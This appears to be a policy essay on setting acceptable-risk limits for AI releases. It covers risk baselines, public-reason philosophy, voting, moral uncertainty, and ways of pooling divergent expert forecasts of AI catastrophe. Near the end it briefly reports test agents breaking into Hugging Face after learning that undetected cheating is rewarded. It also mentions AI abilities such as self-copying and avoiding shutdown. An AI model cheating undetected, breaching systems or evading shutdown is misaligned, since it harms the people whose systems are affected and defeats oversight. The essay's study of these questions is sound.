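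|---|---|---|
| No AI models | 0.10% | 10^-4 |
| The developer's previous model | 0.12% | 6 × 10^-5 |
| The best rival model on the market | 0.14% | 2 × 10^-5 |
| The rival model expected soon | 0.15% | 0 |

The new model's added risk is a hundred times the limit when measured against the first baseline and zero when measured against the last. Koessler and colleagues warn that if the baseline includes models that rivals have yet to release, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

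The problem arises even when everyone's forecasts are correct. Suppose two developers release equally capable models on the same day, and either model alone would raise the success rate from 0.10% to 0.15%. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, since attackers would use the other. Yet together the two releases add 10^-4 a year to the risk. Under a common legal test, an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it, so neither developer would count as a cause. The same difficulty arises in legal cases where two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone.

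Even a strict limit can let risk build up, as in the earlier example of five successive hospital models. If the limit is 10^-6 per release and the baseline is the best rival, each new model can raise the success rate by up to 0.0005 percentage points. After 100 releases that each add this much, the rate has reached 0.15% and the added risk is 10^-4 a year, although no developer has exceeded its limit. Five companies with four releases a year each would make 100 releases in five years.

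A developer could defend the rival baseline much as Anthropic defends its refusal to promise to pause alone, by saying that the baseline measures the actual effect of the developer's decision. That is a fair defense for one company deciding on one release. It doesn't work for a regulator or legislature, whose rules can cover every developer's releases. For such a body, the relevant comparison is with a world in which none of the models is available without adequate safeguards.

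A regulator could fix the baseline risk at a certain date and cap the total increase from all models since then. Safety engineers have some experience with this. Published risk limits in the UK process industries cover all hazards together, so a company has to work out a stricter target for each scenario. If the cap were 10^-5 and the regulator expected ten models, it might allow each one 10^-6. It would then have to decide whether a newcomer gets a share, and how to treat models that attackers use interchangeably, because their risks don't simply add up.

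A fixed baseline also becomes harder to estimate every year. By 2030, hospitals may have replaced their old software and criminals may have found new methods that have nothing to do with AI. Somebody would have to estimate how many attacks would have succeeded without these models, which nobody can observe, and developers would have a strong incentive to argue that the number is high.

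## Justifying a restriction to people who reasonably reject it

The head of the emergency ward and the head of network security both accept that the hospital model will cause one extra death every five years, but they disagree about whether the developer should release it. Whatever the law says, at least one of them will have to live with a rule she has good reason to dislike. Political philosophers have three main accounts of what the law's supporters owe her: one from John Rawls, one from Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier, and one from T. M. Scanlon.

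### Reasons that everyone can share

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) starts from the fact that free societies produce many conflicting religious, philosophical and moral doctrines. He proposes that when citizens argue about fundamental political questions, they should leave aside whose doctrine is true and offer reasons that others could accept as free and equal citizens. His criterion of reciprocity requires anyone who proposes a rule to think it at least reasonable for the others to accept it without being manipulated or dominated. Reasons that people understand can still fail this test, as when the theologian Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake but could not reasonably be expected to accept it.

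An official who wants to restrict the hospital model can appeal to patients' lives or the security of public services. She can't base her case on the claim that such machines offend God. She can't base it on utilitarianism either, because Rawls treats secular moral doctrines like religious ones. An argument that a tiny risk of extinction outweighs everything else, because extinction would prevent trillions of possible people from being born, would probably fail Rawls's test. An appeal to the safety of the next few generations would probably pass, since Rawls describes society as a system of cooperation over generations. Under the same test, a minister couldn't defend release by saying that humanity has a duty to create minds greater than its own.

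Rawls expects people who share reasons to weigh them differently. If officials and citizens have followed public reason, the law that the majority enacts is legitimate and binds even those who think another law would have been more reasonable. A ban could therefore bind the head of network security even if she considers it a mistake. This test is fairly permissive, since a ban, a delay or no rule at all could each pass it, depending on which one the majority chose and the reasons it gave.

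### Different reasons for the same rule

In *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*, Vallier (2010) calls Rawls's kind of view "consensus" because it admits only shared reasons. He defends the alternative, "convergence", on which each person may accept a law for reasons that others reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a trade between someone with apples and someone with bananas. Each has a reason to trade, and neither needs to share or even know the other's.

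Convergence theorists still exclude some reasons. They commonly require a reason to be intelligible, meaning that other people can see it as justified by the standards of the person who holds it. For example, a religious hospital chain might support limits on the model because it regards care of the sick as a sacred duty, and an atheist can see why that is a reason for the chain. Stricter theorists require that a reason be justified by standards everybody shares, or that everybody could hold it, and the chain's reason would probably fail either test.

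Admitting private reasons makes some laws easier to justify and others harder, because people can also use those reasons to reject a law. Under convergence, a law must be justified to every reasonable person, so each of them in effect has a veto. Gaus keeps these vetoes from ruling out all law by letting a law count as justified to anyone who finds it better than having no law on the subject, as *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2024) explains. Whether a law is justified therefore depends heavily on what would happen without it.

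What counts as one law also matters. Gaus would judge laws separately unless they strongly affect each other, so a smoking ban and a corn subsidy each need their own justification. A legislature could reasonably package a rule permitting release with a fund to compensate hospitals that attackers shut down, because the two do affect each other. Someone who rejects the release by itself might accept it with the fund. Adding a corn subsidy to win over one more objector would not justify the release to him.

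Convergence is still the minority view among theorists of public reason. But it suits this subject in one respect, because people's attitudes to risk often rest on convictions they don't expect others to share.

### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a test for conduct, not only for laws. An act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. To decide whether someone's rejection is reasonable, you compare the burden a principle places on her with the burdens the alternatives would place on others. She can't reasonably reject a principle just because it burdens her if every alternative would burden somebody else much more.

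The comparison is between individual people's complaints, so many small complaints don't add up to a big one. If the state delays the hospital model by a month, the developer's shareholders lose some money, but their complaints can't outweigh one patient's complaint about losing her life, however many shareholders there are. But the strongest complaint against the delay probably comes from a different patient, whose hospital suffers an attack that its security staff would have prevented with the model.

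AI researchers have recently taken up this approach. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) describes proposals, following Scanlon, to govern AI systems by norms that people with different stakes would endorse, instead of by adding up preferences.

The test is hard to apply to risk because philosophers disagree about when to measure a person's complaint. Some measure it before anyone knows who will be harmed (*ex ante*), and discount the harm by its probability. In a country of 70 million people, one expected death every five years gives each person an added risk of one in 350 million a year. If the model also makes their hospital slightly safer or cheaper, they have little to complain about. Others measure the complaint after the harm has happened (*ex post*). The release will almost certainly kill someone over the next 50 years,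 and that person can complain of losing their life so that others could have slightly better software. On this view, the release looks very hard to defend.

Each view has an awkward consequence. If we judge complaints by the harm people end up suffering, the test seems to forbid air travel, because planes sometimes crash onto people who never fly. If we judge them by the risk people faced beforehand, the verdict depends on how much people know about who is exposed. Suppose everyone knew that all the deaths would occur at one clinic with 2,000 patients and no security staff. Each patient's added risk would be one in 10,000 a year, which is the UK nuclear regulator's upper limit for a member of the public. Those patients would have a strong complaint about the release, even though it would cause the same number of deaths as before.

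Measuring complaints beforehand also doesn't distinguish scattered deaths from a catastrophe. A model with a one-in-350-million chance each year of killing all 70 million people exposes each of them to the same risk as the hospital model. Societal limits, such as the Dutch nuclear rule, exist because many people think these cases differ. Measuring complaints afterwards doesn't settle the matter either, since a catastrophe will probably never happen and nobody will then have a complaint. If defenders of that view give less weight to complaints about unlikely disasters, they accept part of the case for measuring complaints beforehand. Otherwise, even the most far-fetched disaster can block a release.

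The earlier judgement seems more sensible for ordinary risks spread thinly over people who also benefit, because everyone takes such risks with their own lives and with other people's. It is less convincing when the risk is concentrated on people who gain nothing, so a rule based on it should probably limit the risk to any identifiable group.

### Four rules and three citizens

An example shows how differently these accounts treat the same choice. A legislature is considering four options for the hospital model: having no rule, requiring the developer to report what the model can do before releasing it, requiring a staged release in which hospital security teams get the model a month before anybody else, or banning the release. Three citizens accept the same estimate of the risk, so the example leaves aside disagreement about probabilities.

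| Citizen | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Ban | Staged release | Reporting duty | No rule |
| Moderate | Staged release | Reporting duty | No rule | Ban |
| Sceptic | Reporting duty | No rule | Staged release | Ban |

The alarmed citizen thinks that no company may risk patients' lives to sell a product. The moderate wants defenders to have a head start. The sceptic distrusts regulators and would rather have no rule than a compulsory delay, but he thinks a report is a small burden and gives hospitals a useful warning. All three are informed and argue in good faith.

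Under the convergence view, a rule is justified if each of them prefers it to the default.

| Default | Options that all three prefer to it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Reporting duty | Reporting duty |
| Reporting duty | None | Reporting duty stays |
| Staged release | None | Staged release stays |
| No release | None | Ban stays |

If release is the default, the reporting duty is the only restriction that everyone prefers to it, because the sceptic rejects both the staged release and the ban. If the default is to keep the model off the market, the alarmed citizen prefers that to every form of permission, so her objection rules them all out. The same preferences therefore lead to either a light reporting duty or a complete ban, depending on which default someone chose before consulting these people.

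All three prefer the reporting duty to no rule, so having no rule is hard to defend here whatever the default. But their preferences don't settle which of the other three options to choose, so whichever of those is already in place will stay.

A change in one person's ranking can also change the result. If the sceptic came to see the reporting duty as the first step towards a ban and preferred no rule, there would be no rule that all three preferred to having none. If the alarmed citizen came to prefer a staged release to a ban, all three would prefer it to no release, and the staged release would be justified even if waiting were the default. If having no rule were the default, her change of mind would make no difference.

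The legislature doesn't have to enact a law just because it passes the test. Barrett and Schmidt point out that the principle forbids governments to enforce unjustified laws but doesn't require them to enforce justified ones. The legislature could choose not to enact the reporting duty, even though all three citizens want it.

Rawls's view depends less on the default, since shared reasons may support several of the options and a majority can choose among those. Scanlon's test requires knowing how bad each option is for the people affected, which the rankings don't show. The alarmed citizen can reasonably reject a staged release only if it burdens someone more than a ban would burden someone else. Scanlon's view gives no special treatment to having no rule, so its effects on patients have to be compared with the effects of the other three options.

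### Liberty to build and freedom from imposed risk

The usual argument for allowing release starts from individual freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, supporters of public reason often assume that nobody is naturally subject to anyone else's moral or political authority. Under the resulting presumption against coercion, anyone who wants to stop the developer must justify doing so.

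Barrett and Schmidt offer a more cautious argument for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Many plausible theories treat coercion as wrong unless something justifies it, while others give it no special moral weight. But no plausible theory treats a failure to coerce as wrong in itself. A person who gives some weight to each theory should therefore lean at least slightly against coercion. They make the same point about acts and omissions, since many theories hold that wrongful acts are worse than wrongful omissions and none holds the reverse.

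This supports a weak presumption against a ban, but it leaves out what the developer does. Releasing a model is an act, so if wrongful acts are worse than wrongful omissions, that counts against a harmful release as well as a mistaken ban. The freedom argument also supports protecting the patient, since neither she nor the developer has natural authority over the other. And even without a rule about release, the state is involved, because courts protect the developer's trade secrets and the police would arrest a patient who broke into its data centre to stop the launch.

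The argument for making waiting the default is that nobody should have to bear a serious new risk for someone else's project unless the risk can be justified to her. Applied to everything, this principle would let any reasonable person with a deep objection stop a vaccine, a road or a piece of hospital software, which is a worse form of the paralysis described earlier. Waiting also leaves patients at risk, because criminals were already attacking hospitals before the model existed, and some of those attacks would fail if defenders had it. Supporters of waiting can reply that a developer is responsible for the attacks it makes possible, but not for all the attacks it could have prevented. Many people find that distinction convincing, but consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, don't.

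A narrower default, under which release waits only if a model might do severe and irreversible harm, is easier to defend. Most societies already treat products this way, letting companies sell most goods without approval but requiring it for new medicines. Irreversibility is a good reason for the exception, because a legislature can end a delay next month, whereas a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can't take them back. But it isn't a decisive reason, because delay can also cause irreversible losses, such as the death of a patient in an attack that the model would have prevented. Irreversibility favours waiting only if the worst outcome of release is much worse than the worst outcome of delay. That is plausible for a model that could shut down every hospital in the country, but much less so for one that adds a death every five years and may prevent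 others.

The boundary between the two groups still needs a justification, and public justification can't provide one because the sceptic would reject a low boundary and the alarmed citizen a high one. Without agreement, the legislature would need another default, so somebody has to choose the default on moral grounds before the test can be applied. A developer that describes release as the neutral starting point has already made that choice in its own favour, and so has a campaigner who says that the burden always lies with the builder.

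### Technical rules, idealised citizens and private companies

Even with a default in place, public reason may be a poor guide to technical policy. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that it works best for basic questions, such as whether citizens should have equal political rights, because people agree on enough to answer them. It often can't settle more detailed questions. They give the example of software that predicts which defendants will reoffend. Its designers must decide how many harmless people they are willing to keep in jail to avoid releasing one dangerous person. Shared values such as liberty and safety are relevant, but they don't determine the number. Setting an acceptable risk level raises the same problem. "Patients' lives matter" is a public reason, but it supports a limit of one death every ten years about as well as it supports one every five.

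This is a serious objection to deriving a threshold from public reason alone. It is less damaging if public reason only narrows the options. Public reason can exclude a ban justified only on religious grounds, or a release justified only by the company's share price. Rawls expected several reasonable positions to remain and a vote to decide between them. Stone and Mittelstadt also allow for exceptions, including systems that become part of society's basic structure. A model that ran much of a country's health service might qualify, but a tool that hospitals can do without probably wouldn't.

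A related complaint is that the "public" in these theories consists of citizens with improved information and reasoning, not real people. Without some improvement, the sales director could veto a restriction to protect a bonus. But a regulator could keep improving the sceptic's information and reasoning until he agreed. Barrett and Schmidt face this problem when they consider counting people as reasonable only if they handle moral uncertainty as the two philosophers recommend. They decide against it, partly because the public would then be a small minority, mostly academic philosophers.

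A sensible limit would be to correct people's facts and inferences but leave their values alone. To test the result, Gaus suggests counting a reason if it would survive sustained criticism and new information. A regulator can partly apply this test by publishing its reasons and letting critics challenge them. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas goes further and wants an actual discussion with the people affected, while other theorists are content to work out alone what those people could accept. Henselmans and colleagues mention a proposal to have AI systems model people's counterarguments in advance, but add that current simulations don't meet the standards for deliberation and representation on contested moral questions. For now, a regulator will have to ask patients directly to learn what they object to.

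Real citizens will also disagree about what their idealised selves would accept. Billingham argues in *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification* that society should follow the correct view of public justification even if some citizens think a law fails the test. He may be right about what makes a law justified, but a legislature can't look up the correct view, so it still needs a procedure for deciding whose view to act on.

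Rawls applied his test only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, although he thought it desirable to use public reasons elsewhere. Others extend it much further, as Barrett and Schmidt note. The philosopher Jonathan Quong applies it to all laws, and Gaus applies it to social norms as well. On Rawls's narrower view, a duty to report a model's abilities probably doesn't need a full public justification. A statute that lets an agency ban general-purpose models indefinitely comes closer to a constitutional question, because it gives the state wide control over what people can know and do. A decision to allow a model that could bring down the state also comes closer to a constitutional question. A workable compromise is to apply the full test to the statute that creates and limits the agency's power, and an ordinary legal standard to each decision made under it.

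Another difficulty is that Rawls's requirement doesn't seem to apply to software companies. It applies to judges, officials and candidates for office, but not to the associations of civil society, which he calls the background culture. If companies belong to that culture, a senator who votes to permit the hospital model owes the public reasons that meet the requirement, but the chief executive who releases it doesn't.

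Steingrüber and Baum suggest including companies by asking whether people can go elsewhere. If your AI assistant refuses to buy meat, its developer hasn't coerced you as long as you can easily use another assistant or go to the shop yourself. It might have if everyone had to shop through that assistant. This test is useful for judging what developers impose on their users, but it fits the patient less well. Although she can't escape the risk, the developer hasn't stopped her from doing anything she wanted. Her complaint is that she may be harmed, and calling that coercion stretches the word's usual meaning.

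Scanlon's test fits her complaint more naturally because it also applies to private conduct. The developer must be able to defend its release on principles she couldn't reasonably reject, whether or not it has coerced her. Rawls's view still applies indirectly, because legislators decide whether to leave developers unregulated, and when basic justice is at stake they owe citizens public reasons for doing so. They can't just point out that the developers are private companies, since the question is what private companies should be allowed to do.

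### Deciding by majority

When reasons don't settle a decision, people can vote on it. Stone and Mittelstadt prefer this solution for many detailed questions. In their view, the trouble with power is that some people get to decide for others, not that it limits freedom, since any life shared with others does that. Democratic authorisation removes this objection by giving everyone equal influence, even over decisions on which they never agree.

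Justifying a restriction to people who reasonably reject it doesn't require the public to vote on each model. Legislatures authorise companies to sell insurance and set conditions on how they do so, but don't decide anyone's premium. Legislatures could similarly set the limits on AI risk and leave the testing to experts. Stone and Mittelstadt require free elections in which candidates compete on actual policies, and ways to contest what representatives do once elected.

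If the three citizens decide by majority vote, staged release beats each alternative by two to one. Only the sceptic prefers no rule or the reporting duty to it, and only the alarmed citizen prefers the ban, so it wins whichever option is the default. In a larger population with the same three rankings, it would still win unless the alarmed or the sceptics were a majority on their own. Majority rule therefore removes most of the default's effect, though the default still matters while the legislature is deadlocked or hasn't yet voted.

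Convergence was meant to give the sceptic a rule he could accept, but he now has to obey one that he thinks is worse than having no rule. In return, he gets an equal vote and the chance to repeal the rule later. Steingrüber and Baum argue that a democratic procedure also has values built into it, such as equality, that some people may reasonably reject. If the procedure isn't justified, it is hard to see how it can justify anything else. But this problem applies to every procedure, including the developer's board meeting, and an equal vote is probably easier to defend to someone who lost than any particular risk level is.

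Actual democracies also fail to give citizens equal influence. Rawls complained that organised interests distort public deliberation through large campaign contributions, and AI developers have the money to make them. Stone and Mittelstadt hold that legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect vote can still confer some.

People abroad have no vote, even though criminals can use the hospital model against them. Barrett and Schmidt would give outsiders' objections some weight but insiders' more, partly because insiders know local conditions and are subject to the law's coercion. Those are good reasons when people object to being forced to obey a law, but weaker ones when they object to being exposed to a risk. A patient abroad is in the same danger as one at home, and she knows at least as much about her own hospital.

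### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing why

Legislators can sometimes act without settling an argument. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow a concept from constitutional law, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a rule without resolving their disagreement about the reasons for it. They recommend it when the disagreement looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about this way. Stix and Maas wanted to help researchers worried about AI's present harms cooperate with those worried about its long-term dangers, but the idea also works for the public.

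The reporting duty is a natural candidate for an incompletely theorised agreement. The alarmed citizen supports it because she expects the reports to show that a ban is justified. The moderate wants the information, and the sceptic hopes that a modest law will prevent a stricter one. This kind of agreement is less ambitious than convergence. Convergence theorists say that a law is justified because each person has sufficient reason to accept it, whereas people who make an incompletely theorised agreement may only be trying to get a law passed. They need enough support to pass it, but nobody has to claim that every reasonable person would accept it.

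Such agreements can be brittle. Suppose the first report is that the model can break into most hospital networks. The alarmed citizen will expect the legislature to act, and the sceptic will say he agreed only to reports. They could have discovered this disagreement earlier by discussing their reasons. Stix and Maas regard the method as a stopgap and accept that it may cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy.

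They also warn against agreeing on something too vague to act on, such as "responsible AI development", instead of a policy, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. The Seoul commitments illustrate the danger, since each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable. An agreement on a reporting duty should therefore specify which abilities the developer must report, and when. It could also set a date for reviewing the law, so that the citizens have to return to the argument they postponed.

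### Moral uncertainty

A legislator may be unsure which of the three citizens is right. She could follow whichever view she finds most likely, but that would ignore how much is at stake on the others. Barrett and Schmidt assume that she should instead maximise expected choiceworthiness, a moral version of expected utility. She scores each option from the standpoint of each moral view, multiplies the score by her confidence in that view, and adds up the results. For option *a*, with confidence pᵢ in view *i* and a score of vᵢ(a) on that view, this is

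expected choiceworthiness of *a* = Σ pᵢ × vᵢ(a).

The scores below are invented but preserve the three citizens' rankings. The last column gives the total for a legislator with 20% confidence in the alarmed view and 40% in each of the others.

| Option | Alarmed view | Moderate view | Sceptical view | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | −100 | 0 | 8 | −16.8 |
| Reporting duty | −80 | 5 | 10 | −10 |
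| Staged release | −20 | 10 | −10 | −4 |
| Ban | 0 | −10 | −30 | −16 |

The staged release comes out best, although it isn't publicly justified to the sceptic, who thinks it is worse than no rule. It stays best while her confidence in the alarmed view is between about 11% and 50%, if she splits the rest equally across the other views. Below that range she should choose the reporting duty, and above it the ban.

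Barrett and Schmidt use this framework to ask whether governments should follow public justification as a rule, and they find several reasons to do so. If a reasonable person thinks a law is unjustified, there is a fair chance she is right. Philosophers who say that unjustified laws are disrespectful or destabilising may be right. The weak presumption against coercion also supports the rule. And if a law fails only when somebody finds it worse than having no law, the laws that fail are the ones most likely to be seriously wrong.

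But a government can also do serious wrong by failing to act. People usually agree on laws that prevent disasters, such as laws against widespread violence. Barrett and Schmidt argue that this agreement fails when people dispute whether something matters at all, not just how much. In one of their examples, someone who thinks animals have no moral status may reject a tax on meat, yet if there is a decent chance that animals do matter, leaving billions of them to suffer is a grave moral risk. People in the distant future are another example, since some reasonable people deny that the state owes them anything.

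Barrett and Schmidt therefore conclude that moral uncertainty supports treating public justification only as a strong consideration that very high stakes can override. Everyone in the hospital case agrees that patients matter, so the citizens' objections are mostly about how much they matter, and a legislator should be slow to overrule them. With an AI model that might cause human extinction, people also disagree partly about whether the loss of future generations counts. Barrett and Schmidt think that giving every reasonable person a veto does the most damage in this kind of disagreement.

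Comparing scores across moral views is also the easiest part of the method to abuse, because whoever decides how to compare them can produce almost any result. If the alarmed citizen multiplied all her scores by ten, her ranking would stay the same, but the staged release would beat the reporting duty at 1.2% confidence in her view, and the ban would win at about 9%. Barrett and Schmidt think defenders of the method can answer this objection. They also mention alternatives that avoid these comparisons, such as bargaining or voting among the moral views.

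They suggest treating public justification as a matter of degree, so that an objection counts for more when more reasonable people share it and when they feel it more strongly. If a few sceptics found a staged release slightly worse than no rule, their objection would be a minor obstacle, but if a third of the country thought it a disaster, only a very grave danger could outweigh their objection. This gives a legislature that already has the votes a reason to keep negotiating. If it shortened the delay from a month to two weeks, hospitals would lose some of their head start, but many of the sceptics might accept the rule.

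## Who bears the burden of proof when probability estimates differ

The alarmed citizen, the moderate and the sceptic all accepted the same estimate of the hospital model's risk. But experts' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so a legislature has to decide which estimate to act on, and what happens if nobody can prove their estimate is right.

### Disagreement about facts and about values

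The head of the emergency ward and the head of network security agree on the number of deaths, so their dispute is about values. But a minister who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten and another who puts it at one in 100,000 may have the same values and disagree only about the facts.

Disputes about AI catastrophe seem to be mostly factual. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover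 from a failure. However, podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, so values may matter more than the transcripts suggest.

Someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely can't reasonably reject a restriction based on another person's higher estimate if the evidence clearly favours that estimate. But when the evidence leaves competent people far apart, a factual disagreement can be as reasonable as a moral one. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls let citizens appeal to the conclusions of science only when these are not controversial. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a similar argument about AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a policymaker who acts on a forecast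 must be able to explain it to the public.

This gives the sceptic good grounds to reject the estimate, but he may still have reason to accept the restriction. If he puts the chance of human extinction at 0.12%, that implies 9.6 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, so he might well accept a cheap restriction that removed a good part of the risk. His case against a restriction is much stronger if it is worthwhile only on someone else's estimate. Even then, a person exposed to the risk who thinks catastrophe likely can object to the sceptic's low estimate being used to justify that exposure. Which of them the law has to satisfy depends on the default, and choosing the default is a moral decision.

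### How far apart the estimates are

The table gives median estimates for outcomes by 2100. The 2022 figures come from a forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor consider the best exercise of its kind. The 2024 figure comes from a survey of researchers that Hanania cites in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* The 2026 figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars.

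| Who | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Late 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 0.38% |
| AI experts | Late 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 3% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | 10% |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity | 5% |
| Four leading AI models | September 2026 | AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity | 12.3% |

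The medians leave out most of the variation in individual estimates. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to estimate it sensibly.

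Estimates differ partly because people answer different questions. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, but a large financial loss could count as a catastrophe. People also assume different rates of AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the 2026 panel's median estimate for 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

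Discussion barely narrows the gap. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI in April and May 2023. They read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks, with the median sceptic spending 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but the sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen only from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics', down from 250 times. Even that change overstates how much they persuaded each other. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk.

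The participants also looked for questions whose answers, once known, would bring the two groups' estimates closer together. One of the best was whether, by 2030, outside evaluators would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but the participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The groups started from different views of how the world works. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

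The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, and found the concerned ones through the project's funder and the effective altruism movement, so a typical expert might be easier to persuade. Still, a legislature may wait a long time for experts to agree, and it may not need full agreement. One sceptic in the project thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance.

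### Combining the estimates

Suppose that three experts put the probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1. A permanent restriction would prevent it entirely but cost $5 billion in lost benefits. All of these numbers are invented. The restriction is worthwhile if

p × $1,000 billion > $5 billion,

that is, if the probability p is above 0.005. The legislature could combine the estimates by taking their arithmetic mean, their median or their geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product.

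| Rule | Combined probability | Expected loss prevented | Restriction worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.034 | $34 billion | Yes |
| Median | 0.001 | $1 billion | No |
| Geometric mean | 0.001 | $1 billion | No |

The experts haven't changed their minds between one row and the next, so the official who picks the rule decides the policy.

There is a decent argument for each rule. The arithmetic mean makes sense if the legislature thinks that one of the experts is right and that each is equally likely to be. Even if it gives the alarmed expert only a 5% chance of being right and splits the rest equally between the other two, the combined probability is still just above 0.005. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three are making rough estimates of the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The median is the hardest to manipulate.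 Under the arithmetic mean, one expert who says 0.1 keeps the result above 0.005 even if 18 others say zero, and under the geometric mean, a single estimate of zero makes the result zero.

With the arithmetic mean, the result also depends on whether the legislature averages the estimates before or after they are updated on new evidence. Suppose a test result is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The legislature gets a probability of 0.26 if it averages first and then updates, but 0.18 if each expert updates before it averages. Logarithmic pooling, a close relative of the geometric mean, gives about 0.01 in either order. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests this method for experts who have all studied the same evidence.

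Combining estimates from experts with independent evidence requires another method, because two separate reasons for worry should count for more than one. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent confidence that it won't, one standard rule combines the estimates into 4.2%. If the remainder represents only ignorance, the same rule gives 32%, because both experts have some evidence for a catastrophe and neither has any against it.

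Lohn would have policymakers ask how strong the evidence is on each side as well as how probable the outcome is. He gives the example of a die with three visible faces, one marked with a star and two blank. The three hidden faces could also have stars, so the die has between one and four, and someone who had to name a probability of rolling a star would probably say one in three. Similarly, a forecaster who puts the probability of an AI outcome at 25% might have good evidence both ways or know almost nothing. Lohn accepts that his methods sometimes give strange results and are still attempts to quantify the unknowable.

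For a decision about costs and benefits, a weighted arithmetic mean of the estimates seems the most defensible choice, because a small chance that the alarmed expert is right is part of the risk. The weights then need to be justified, and forecasting records offer some help. Todd (2026) finds in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts did better but also underestimated it. This is a reason not to rely on the superforecasters' low estimates alone. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, since someone can predict next year's capabilities well and still be badly wrong about whether they will kill anyone.

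### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should give up on probabilities of extinction from AI. A forecaster can normally defend a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record. Insurers have records of car accidents, and astronomers can use physics and data on thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur. Nobody has a similar basis for estimating the probability of extinction from AI.

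A track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a number below 1%. Telling which is better with 95% confidence would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate small risks a thousandfold for a whole career without anyone noticing. They also suspect that people already worried about AI are more likely to join the field. When they republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they added that the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

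They conclude that people who want to restrict freedom must justify their probabilities, and that governments should choose policies that help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk turns out to be negligible. They think restricting AI development fails that test and would probably increase existential risk.

In 2026, the Breakthrough Journal published a related argument by two writers who had spent much of their careers questioning predictions of environmental catastrophe. They want analysts to examine the actual pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind precise-looking numbers. They say this approach shows that new risks usually resemble old ones and that the remedies are less sweeping than either side expects. They point out that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested with standard safeguards deliberately switched off, and had learned from training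 that undetected cheating is rewarded. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards.

They also object to using extinction as the standard. A 2025 study by the research organisation RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. They argue that focusing on extinction distracts people from plausible catastrophes in which humans misuse AI.

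Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* adds that once a calculation includes extinction, almost any sacrifice to avoid it looks tolerable. It recommends following the physicists who asked in 1942 whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, found that it couldn't, and tested a bomb three years later.

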